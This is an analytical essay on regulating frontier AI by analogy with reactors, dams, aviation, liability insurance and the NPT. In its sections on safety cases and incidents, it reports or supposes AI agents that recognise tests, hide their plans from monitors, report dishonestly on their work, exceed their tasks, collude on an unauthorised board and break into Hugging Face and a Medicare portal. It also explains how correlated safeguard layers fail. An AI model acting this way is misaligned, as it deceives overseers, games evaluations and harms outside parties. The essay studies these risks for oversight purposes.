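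### What AI developers would have to show

Stuart Russell has often compared AI with nuclear reactors, whose operators have to support their safety claims with a calculated failure rate. The heads of AI companies instead give personal estimates of the chance of catastrophe, at levels no reactor regulator would tolerate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. Spread evenly over ten years, that would be about 2.8% a year, or 280 times the NRC's benchmark for core damage, and the harm could be far greater. But Amodei was guessing about the whole future of AI, including how people use it, while the benchmark applies to a single reactor. The stronger part of Russell's complaint is that nobody has a calculated failure rate to replace Amodei's guess.

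*Affirmative Safety* (2024), by Akash Wasil, Joshua Clymer and colleagues, proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer. A regulator would set thresholds for particular risks, and a company would have to show that its activities stay below them before it develops or deploys a high-risk system. The company's technical evidence would cover the model's behavior, internal workings and training. The company would also have to supply evidence about itself, such as how it protects information and whether it can respond to an emergency. Cullen similarly insisted on examining the management as well as the platform.

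*Safety Cases* (2024), an earlier framework that Clymer also worked on, explains how a developer could build the argument. The developer lists the outcomes it must prevent, divides the AI system and its surroundings into subsystems, and argues that each is unlikely to cause one of those outcomes. It then looks for harmful ways in which the subsystems could interact. It can put a probability on each claim and combine them, much as an event tree does. The framework allows four main kinds of argument:

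- **Inability.** The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control.** Outside measures, such as monitoring and restricted access, would stop it.
- **Trustworthiness.** The model could cause a catastrophe but will behave as intended.
- **Deference.** Other AI systems, which people have good reason to trust, judge it to be safe.

The easiest safety argument to test is inability, meaning that the model isn't capable of causing the harm, but developers can no longer use it once models become capable enough. A developer then has to rely on control, meaning that its safeguards would prevent the harm, or on trustworthiness. It can measure how well the safeguards work by attacking them, but it has to infer trustworthiness from the model's behaviour and internals.

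*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that safety cases could help both governments and companies that regulate themselves, but that more work is needed before the cases can substantially inform decisions. In safety case sketches from the same year, Anthropic wrote that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It added that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and would ideally end with an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

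### OpenAI's commitment

On 28 September 2026, after a summer of incidents with its agents, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success at tasks). The statement, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, is more cautious about safety cases themselves. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

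The guidelines, which cover training but not deployment, call for live monitoring that can pause a run automatically and for unalterable records of what agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Before a run, staff would write down how it could go wrong, and the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would add the board and ordinary technical staff. The guidelines' three approvers all work for the company that wants the run to continue, whereas a platform operator needed the regulator's acceptance.

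By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. In September the company dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after an internal check because, thezvi reports, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more often went beyond its task without asking. This is some evidence that a developer will act on bad results, although OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and so lost less by waiting than a company with nothing else to sell would have.

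OpenAI has also invited outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, each specific enough for someone to refute. The claims, as thezvi lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training did not reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

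### What the proof would lack

Apollo's four claims could fail together, as the flooded generators did. Suppose a model had learned to recognise tests and to keep its plans out of its written reasoning. The tests would then find nothing, the records of internal use might look clean, and the monitors would miss the plans.

The same problem affects layers of protection. OpenAI says it uses several, including sandboxes (sealed computing environments), monitoring and the model's own training, so that others can help if one fails. If three independent layers each missed one attempt in 100, one in a million would get past all three. But the layers may not be independent. A model skilled enough to find a hole in a sandbox may also be better at misleading a monitor, and a monitor that is another copy of the same model may have the same blind spots. Developers could reduce this overlap with different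 kinds of safeguards, such as cutting the physical network connection, which works no matter how persuasive the model is. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out. These attempts could show how often two layers fail together.

Developers also lack failure rates for the events that matter most. They can run far more tests than a reactor operator can, and three million tests without a failure would support a failure rate below one in a million. But at that rate, a service that handled ten million tasks a day could fail ten times a day. The tests must also resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not captured. An event tree drawn up before that trial would have omitted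 those failures. The company paused access and wrote new tests.

The proposed capability thresholds don't provide a failure rate either. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, Altman and Brockman suggest defining shared levels of capability using perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. A regulator could use these levels to decide when to demand a safety case, but not whether to accept it, because perplexity doesn't measure how often a model causes harm.

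An aircraft or a platform also has a settled design and known operating conditions. Long (2026), a doctoral student in York's safety research community, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which people will use it. They usually consider intended use and leave out deliberate abuse. Long argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific problems. The boundary is hard to draw when an agent can write its own tools or pass work to other agents. During a training run, the model also changes while reviewers read the case. Approving one saved version at a time would help, though reviewers would face the same stream of updates as with an impact statement.

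Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a platform behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is present. OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels at which a run must stop. Suppose a model recognises 90% of three million tests and would behave well in those however it behaves elsewhere. Only the other 300,000 tests are informative, and they support a failure rate of one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, a perfect score is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

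Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The comparable step for AI would be to monitor models in real use and build tests from real tasks, but this only helps with failures that are survivable the first time. A model is also harder to investigate than Volkswagen's cars, because engineers wrote the cars' deceptive software deliberately, while a model could learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it.

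Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, concludes that companies should not yet be allowed to proceed based on safety cases. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so weak cases will be accepted under commercial pressure. He also thinks that blocking only deployment, like licensing only release, would come too late to prevent the model's theft. He prefers immediate limits on AI research, such as barring companies from using a model for that research until six months after they make it.

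The Nimrod example makes Westover's worry about approval credible. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi has a similar worry about the audited risk reports that Amodei wants Congress to require. According to thezvi, Anthropic already wrote one framework to satisfy California's law, separate from the policy it really follows. But Westover's argument depends on what happens when a safety case is unconvincing. If an independent reviewer must reject it, the model is stopped, which is what Westover wants. If the company or a friendly auditor decides, Westover is probably right.

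### Starting without failure data

Defenders of AI development can reply that reactors and aircraft also began without failure data. The first large American nuclear power station opened in 1957, 18 years before Rasmussen's study. Airlines flew passengers long before regulators could require catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If governments had insisted on such numbers at the start, neither industry could have developed and gathered the data needed to calculate them.

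This is a good argument against requiring every AI system to meet a numerical target, but a weaker one for going ahead without proof, because early reactor engineers had other ways of limiting the damage. They put experimental reactors in remote places and added containment buildings to later ones near towns. Regulators assumed that a severe accident would happen and asked whether the plant could contain it, rather than calculating how likely one was. In 1954 government researchers deliberately destroyed a small reactor in the Idaho desert to see what an extreme surge of power would do.

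Aircraft designers learned from crashes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, killing 56 people, Britain grounded the fleet. Investigators put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until the metal failed from fatigue, and later designers avoided the fault. Learning this way requires an accident that is small enough for society to survive, leaves evidence, and involves a machine that the authorities can withdraw.

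A model in a sealed laboratory can meet those conditions. Its developer could assume that the model will misbehave, show that the laboratory would contain it, and give it wider access as evidence accumulates. Reviewers could judge this safety case without a failure rate for the model, but they would need to test the containment against better models as they appear. Published weights can't meet the conditions because nobody can recall the files. Their developer would have to argue inability by showing that the model could not cause a catastrophe even after a stranger had retrained it.

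## Inspection, accident reporting and liability

A safety case that was sound when a regulator accepted it can be out of date ten years later, because concrete cracks and experienced staff retire. Regulators of older industries therefore keep inspecting after approval. When inspection fails to prevent an accident, other rules determine who is told about it and who pays for the damage.

### Half a century of inspections at Oroville

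American regulators classify dams by what would happen if they failed. The failure of a high-hazard dam would probably kill someone. The failure of a significant-hazard dam probably wouldn't, but it could damage property or the environment. The failure of a low-hazard dam would damage little besides its owner's land. The class doesn't depend on the dam's condition, so a new, sound dam above a town is still high-hazard.

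Since 1965, FERC has required owners to have an independent consultant inspect their dams at least every five years, in addition to inspections by FERC's own staff. The rule now covers high-hazard dams and other large ones.

Oroville Dam in northern California, the tallest in the country, had all of these inspections. On 7 February 2017 its owner, the state's Department of Water Resources, was releasing water down the main spillway, a steep concrete chute. Water got through cracks and joints, lifted part of the slab and began to erode the weak rock underneath. Operators reduced the flow to limit the damage, so the lake rose. Four days later it overflowed the emergency spillway for the first time, according to FERC. That spillway was a concrete crest above a natural hillside, which eroded so quickly that officials feared the crest would collapse. They evacuated 188,000 people, according to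 *Final verdict on Oroville Dam* (Kasler and Sabalow, 2018).

FERC made the department commission an outside investigation. Two professional associations recommended the six investigators, whose appointment required FERC's approval. The Independent Forensic Team (2018) found that the chute had cracked almost as soon as it was finished. In 1969 observers called the large flows from the drains under it "mystifying". Nobody did much about the cracks or the flows, and inspectors came to regard both as normal.

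The different kinds of inspection missed the weakness for different reasons:

- Routine inspectors often looked at the chute from a deck at the top, where they could see only its upper, flat part.
- The five-year reviews concentrated on what had changed since the previous review, so a defect dating from construction did not stand out. Some descriptions had simply passed from one report to the next by cut and paste.
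- In 2014 a group that met to imagine how the dam could fail came close to describing what happened in 2017, but ruled it out. The group was mainly looking for failures that would release the reservoir, and it believed that the rock would not erode.

The department's own files contradicted that belief. Geologists had recorded deeply weathered rock in 1948 and 1961. When outside groups questioned the emergency spillway in the early 2000s, the department wrote that the bedrock would not erode, and attached drilling records that indicated it could. FERC apparently did not notice the discrepancy. A 2009 study assumed 3 to 4 feet of loose material, although its table listed weathered rock to a depth of 36.5 feet.

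The investigators concluded that more frequent inspections are not always enough. A closer look at the chute would have revealed only cracks that inspectors already knew about and did not consider serious. But the investigators found no record that anyone had ever reviewed the chute's design, construction and performance in detail. In response, FERC (2021) adopted a rule that has consultants alternate between a periodic inspection and a comprehensive assessment, which covers the original design, the construction history and the adequacy of the spillways. Each dam should therefore get a comprehensive assessment every ten years.

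AI evaluators could easily repeat the mistake of the five-year reviews. If they mainly compare each new model with its predecessor, they will overlook any weakness that both models share. Staff who see the same odd behaviour in every model may also stop reporting it.

Finding a defect does not guarantee that the owner will fix it. The Oroville investigators noted that regulators struggle to make owners comply because they can reasonably impose only limited penalties. In 2018 FERC revoked the licence of Edenville Dam in Michigan after years of disputes over its undersized spillways. The owner had to stop generating power, but the reservoir remained, and the dam collapsed in May 2020. An AI company that lost permission to sell a model would similarly still have the model on its servers.

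### Inspectors on site and on the payroll

The NRC stations its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, usually at least two per site. It began doing so in the late 1970s. These resident inspectors can go almost anywhere in the plant without notice, and the NRC normally moves them after seven years so that they do not grow too close to the staff.

Even daily access to a plant does not ensure that inspectors catch a dangerous fault in time. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had suspected cracks in the lids of such plants and wanted Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but it let the plant run until February 2002.

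The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies much more on the companies it regulates. It does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees did this work, and about 45 FAA staff oversaw them.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, false readings from one sensor made a program called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to such a fault within about four seconds. In a 2020 report, the House transportation committee revealed that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic, and that Boeing had not told the FAA.

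During development, Boeing also gave MCAS much more power to move the tail. In 2019 a panel of regulators from several countries found that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. According to the House report, 39% of the authorised employees who answered a Boeing survey in 2016 had felt undue pressure. Congress kept delegation in December 2020, but the FAA now has to approve the individual employees who do the checking, and their managers may not interfere.

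An AI regulator would probably have to delegate too, because most of the experts work for the companies. The 737 MAX suggests that the regulator should at least check features itself when they are new or change late in development.

### How aviation learns from accidents

American aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident and of certain serious incidents, such as a failure of the flight controls. They must also preserve the wreckage and recordings. Because a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), regulates airlines, the NTSB can criticise the regulator without criticising itself. The airline and the manufacturer lend experts to the investigation, but the board writes the conclusions. Lawyers can't use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate. The FAA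 must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, though it may reject them.

Airlines also learn from near misses. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake there and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never got the warning.

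Since 1976, pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. NASA runs the system because pilots were reluctant to confess to the FAA, which could take away their licences. The FAA will not usually fine or suspend someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

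A confidential reporting system like the one for airline pilots could help AI developers. Models from several companies broke into outside systems during tests this year, and the first company to notice could have warned the others. But confidentiality would be harder to provide than it is for tens of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so the details of an incident would often identify the one involved.

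### Who pays for a reactor accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because electricity companies and reactor makers were unwilling to risk unlimited liability. The reactor's owner has to pay for harm to the public, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. After a severe release of radioactivity, the owner also gives up most legal defences, so victims do not have to prove carelessness. In return, the act caps how much the industry has to pay.

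The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes how the money comes in layers. The amounts per site and per reactor were still in force in August 2026, according to the eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*. The totals are based on the 95 reactors in the pool in 2025.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers, in return for the owner's premiums | $500 million per site |
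| Industry pool | Owners of all large reactors, after the accident | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge | The same owners | 5% more, about $0.75 billion in total |
| Anything further | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The first three layers add up to about $16.3 billion. Owners pay nothing into the pool until an accident uses up the first layer. After that they pay at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount.

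No accident has yet required money from the pool. During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced money for living expenses to families who had left the area, and some families later returned what they hadn't spent. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, and the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

Critics call the cap on the nuclear industry's liability a subsidy, because the industry does not have to insure against the worst accidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) compares the cap with the damage to the public from the Fukushima accident, which exceeded $90 billion. If three reactors at one American site failed in the same way, the industry would owe at most $47.8 billion.

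*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes similar layers for AI catastrophes, with the government paying whatever the private layers don't cover. It credits Price-Anderson with giving insurers the confidence to enter the nuclear market. But American law doesn't guarantee government money for an accident at a large power reactor. Congress would have to decide whether to provide money beyond the private layers, and the act doesn't specify where it would come from. A guarantee for AI companies would therefore be more generous than the nuclear precedent.

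The pool may also have made reactors safer, since an accident at any plant could cost every owner $158 million per reactor. After Three Mile Island, the owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. The institute warned the owner of Peach Bottom about the plant before the NRC shut it down in 1987. It later took its complaints to the company's board, and the two top executives lost their jobs.

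### Trout's proposal for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying most of this to frontier AI. The rules would cover "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be liable, up to a cap and without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance.

Mandatory liability insurance matters because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million, so it wouldn't spend $100 million a year on a precaution that removed the risk. If it had to buy $200 billion of liability cover, an accurate premium would be at least $200 million a year, and it would save money by taking the precaution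 and avoiding that premium.

Trout mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which raising the cap probably wouldn't make developers more careful. He argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the danger, and that an insurance premium would make them pay for that risk in advance. No single insurer could cover such losses, so insurers would have to work together, and he expects this to lead them to inspect developers and fund safety research, as nuclear insurers have done.

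Insurers don't always make their customers safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that critics have found insurers underpricing policies to win business and encouraging customers to hide information. Trout concludes that a broad requirement to insure against every AI risk would work poorly. He prefers a requirement that covers only catastrophes, with a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers. A developer could not meet this requirement through an insurance company that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance company but states that it did not fund the research.

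His scheme works only if courts can recognise a critical occurrence. Instruments can measure a release of radiation and trace it to a plant, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem unclear. Making only the developer liable would also give a hospital less reason to use a model carefully, because the hospital would not have to pay for a reckless mistake that was part of a critical occurrence.

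Spreading the cost would also be harder. Six developers sharing a $200 billion liability equally would each owe about $33 billion. Developers also use similar methods, so a single flaw could affect several of them in the same year.

No insurer could compensate the victims of human extinction. For risks that no private insurer can cover, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests that the government charge developers fees based on the risk they pose and spend the money on research to reduce it. The fees would give developers a reason to be careful before a disaster, but someone would still have to estimate the risk.

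### Who checks AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These pledges are the closest thing AI has to resident inspectors. An evaluator who is present during training can see problems that someone testing a finished model would miss. But unlike NRC inspectors, who have a legal right to enter nuclear plants, these evaluators need the company's permission.

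On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the companies as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess both, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process.

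The Accord is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence* (2026). It does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore pass audits that tested different things. The AI task force that the administration set up in the autumn has since met the companies and set a deadline for an external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

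The states have gone further. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, and California has chosen a registry of auditors. A registry lets officials exclude incompetent auditors, but companies can still choose the most lenient auditor on it.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce and regularly review each large developer. Baker Botts reports that an evaluator who found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours. This would improve on the Accord because the evaluator would owe a duty to someone other than the client. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it might end Illinois's audits.

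Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared auditing in nine regimes to decide who should audit AI. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, because these tests involve sensitive information and checking a developer's claims is expensive. They think private auditors under public oversight could handle company governance, security and tests that need only ordinary access to the model. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff. The FAA's experience with Boeing supports this division of work, since the most important part of the aircraft was the one the FAA knew least about.

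### Two incidents under aviation's rules

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026 while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. On 26 August, OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

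An aviation-style duty to notify would have changed little here, because it starts when the operator knows what has happened. An airline knows when one of its aircraft has crashed, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to identify its own agents. A useful AI rule would also have to require monitoring that detects such an attack while it is happening. The duty to preserve evidence would be easy to apply to AI, since a developer can keep the agents' messages and a copy of the test environment.

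The investigations came out 37 days after OpenAI identified its agents, whereas the NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report on an air accident. But METR and Redwood had no legal power to demand evidence, and no regulator has to respond to their findings. The Oroville investigation is a model for a compromise that would not need a new agency. The company would pay, outside bodies would recommend the investigators, and the regulator would have to approve them.

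In the second incident, OpenAI's agents accessed an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days later. Immediate notification would have informed the government that much sooner. OpenAI would also have missed the 15-day limit in the AI Kill Switch Act unless it learned of the access on or after 26 August.

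A rule copied word for word from aviation might have missed the Medicare incident. Aviation rules define an accident as an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage, and operators must report lesser events only if they are on a list. An AI rule would need its own list, which should include any unauthorised entry into an outside system, whether or not the agent took anything. Otherwise the developer would have to judge how serious the entry was before telling the system's owner, who may be better placed to judge.

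In aviation, under the 1944 Chicago Convention and its later rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries where companies designed and built it take part. Similar rules for AI would put Australia in charge in the portal case, with American officials and OpenAI assisting. But much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's own records, and Australia has no comparable treaty that would let it request them.

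## The nuclear bargain and why states accepted it

Nuclear inspectors can demand records from a foreign government because that government has signed a treaty allowing it. Negotiating that system took 25 years, and the most ambitious version failed first.

### From the Baruch Plan to the treaty

The UN General Assembly's first resolution, in January 1946, set up an Atomic Energy Commission. Two months later, a panel advising the US State Department that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer finished the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The panel doubted that inspection alone could work. If every country could mine uranium and run enrichment plants, inspectors would have to determine what each one intended, and rivals would not trust their findings. The panel therefore wanted an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, leaving governments with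 safer activities such as research. A uranium mine owned by anyone else would then be a violation, whatever its owner intended.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN that June. It guaranteed that violators would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Either order would have left one side exposed. The Americans would have disarmed before knowing whether the controls worked, or the Soviets would have admitted inspectors while only the Americans had the bomb.

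Backovsky and Bryson recount in *Going Nuclear?* that a Soviet veto ended the plan. Better drafting would probably not have saved it. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that neither Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. He quotes Andrei Gromyko, who had argued the Soviet case at the UN and was certain four decades later that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, months after an American intelligence report had given 1950 as the earliest possible date.

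In 1953 President Eisenhower offered a more modest deal, called Atoms for Peace. Countries would get help with civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. The IAEA followed in 1957 to promote the technology and check that countries kept their promise. The programme also spread the means of making bombs. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor from Canada that used American heavy water.

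After China's first nuclear test in 1964, the two superpowers had a reason to cooperate, because neither wanted more nuclear-armed states. They began serious negotiations in Geneva in 1965, and the NPT opened for signature in 1968. By the time the treaty took effect in 1970, the IAEA had had 13 years to train inspectors and earn trust. Backovsky and Bryson think this head start was crucial, and argue for founding an AI agency before there is a treaty to enforce.

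### The exchange, article by article

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. All other members join as non-nuclear-weapon states.

| Article | What it requires or allows | Who gives something up |
|---|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not hand over bombs or help others to make them | Nuclear-weapon states, though few wanted to share |
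| II | Non-nuclear-weapon states may not acquire or make bombs | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
| III | Non-nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, and no member may export such material without safeguards | Mainly non-nuclear-weapon states |
| IV | All members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and those able to help others should do so | Countries with the technology |
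| VI | All members must "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Nuclear-weapon states, at no fixed date |

The obligations are lopsided, because Articles II and III impose specific duties that inspectors can check, while Article VI has no timetable. The superpowers also wrote Article I to suit their alliances. It forbids handing over control of a bomb but not stationing one abroad, so the United States could keep its own bombs in West Germany under American guard.

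Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a weakness because it lets members enrich uranium or extract plutonium for peaceful purposes. A member can therefore legally come close to having a weapon.

Under Article X, a member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". It must tell the other members and the Security Council what those events are, but it doesn't need their approval. In 1968 some industrial countries would not renounce nuclear weapons permanently, so the treaty's initial term was 25 years. Its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

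An AI treaty with the same exit clause would give little protection. The hypothetical training run of 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the first section took 100 days. A state that started such a run on the day it gave notice would have nearly finished it when its treaty obligations ended.

### Why only nine states have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might be able to build nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had named eight that might have them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then. India and South Africa built them later, and the other four never did.

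Ten states have built nuclear weapons. Five did so in the 20 years from 1945 to 1964, and five more in the 62 years since: Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The rate fell from one new nuclear state every four years to about one every 12, even though many more countries became able to build the weapons. South Africa later dismantled its six warheads, which leaves nine nuclear-armed states.

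The forecasts may have been too gloomy from the start. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. Many forecasters also assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. The British politician Denis Healey wrote in 1960 that no country had yet resisted the temptation. But some countries that could have built a bomb did not, and the treaty is only one of several possible reasons.

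In an essay for the American journal *Foreign Affairs* in September 2026, available in Russian as Minval Politika's *Foreign Affairs*, Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda give more credit to other causes:

- **Pressure from an ally.** South Korea and Taiwan stopped after the United States offered protection and access to its market, and threatened to withdraw military support.
- **Cost.** Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb was too expensive.
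- **Changes at home.** Argentina and Brazil became democracies and turned towards regional cooperation. South Africa disarmed as apartheid was ending.
- **Force.** Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria.

The dates support LaRoche and Panda. Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors in 1991, but joined the NPT only in 1995 and 1998. South Africa began dismantling its bombs before it joined. Taiwan signed in 1968 but worked on a weapon in secret until the United States made it stop in 1988. Joining the treaty did not end the programme in any of the four cases.

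But the treaty can still have mattered to states that never started a weapons program. A simple model helps identify which governments a treaty can reassure. Suppose a government values a region without bombs at 3, a region where both it and its rival have them at 1, and being the only one without them at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back from building bombs with probability p, then holding back itself has an expected value of 3p.

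Suppose also that having the only bomb in the region is worth 2, because of the expense and the sanctions. Building one is worth 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, and the government does better by holding back whenever p is more than one half. Inspections that raise p from 0.4 to 0.6 change its decision. But if having the only bomb is worth 4, building is worth 3p + 1, which is always more than the 3p from holding back. Inspections then make no difference, and the government will hold back only if there is a penalty for building, or a reward for holding back, worth more than 1.

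Most states seem to have been closer to the first case. Robichaud argues that the great majority weighed the costs and benefits and decided against the bomb, and that the treaty and regional nuclear-free zones let them signal this to their neighbours. He thinks a worldwide norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than guarantees, controls or sanctions. But the norm's effect is hard to measure separately from the lack of interest that helped create it. The treaty probably held back states that were willing to abstain if others did, while alliances and threats were the main restraint on the few that were unwilling.

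### North Korea, Iran and the unkept promise

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and claimed that it needed only one more day of notice because it had already served the rest. It tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council has repeatedly imposed sanctions, but North Korea still has nuclear weapons.

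Iran has stayed in the treaty. In 2002 an exile group revealed that it was building a secret enrichment plant, and in 2005 the IAEA's board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement. The Security Council began imposing sanctions in 2006. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, enough for power reactors but far below weapons grade, and most of the sanctions ended. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching to 60%.

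On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites nine days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors, who could no longer verify where its uranium enriched to 60% was. UN sanctions returned that September. The United States carried out another military operation against Iran in spring 2026 (War on the Rocks, 2026). That November, Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

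In both cases inspectors raised the alarm years before anyone had a bomb. But the treaty has no penalties. The IAEA's board can only report a violation to the Security Council, where five states have the veto that Baruch wanted to remove. An AI treaty enforced the same way could punish a small country, but not the United States or China.

The nuclear-weapon states have a poor record on Article VI too. According to Robichaud, the two superpowers together had about 57,000 warheads when the Cold War ended. They later made deep cuts, but their last treaty, New START, which allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, Russia and China all want to upgrade their arsenals and deploy more strategic weapons.

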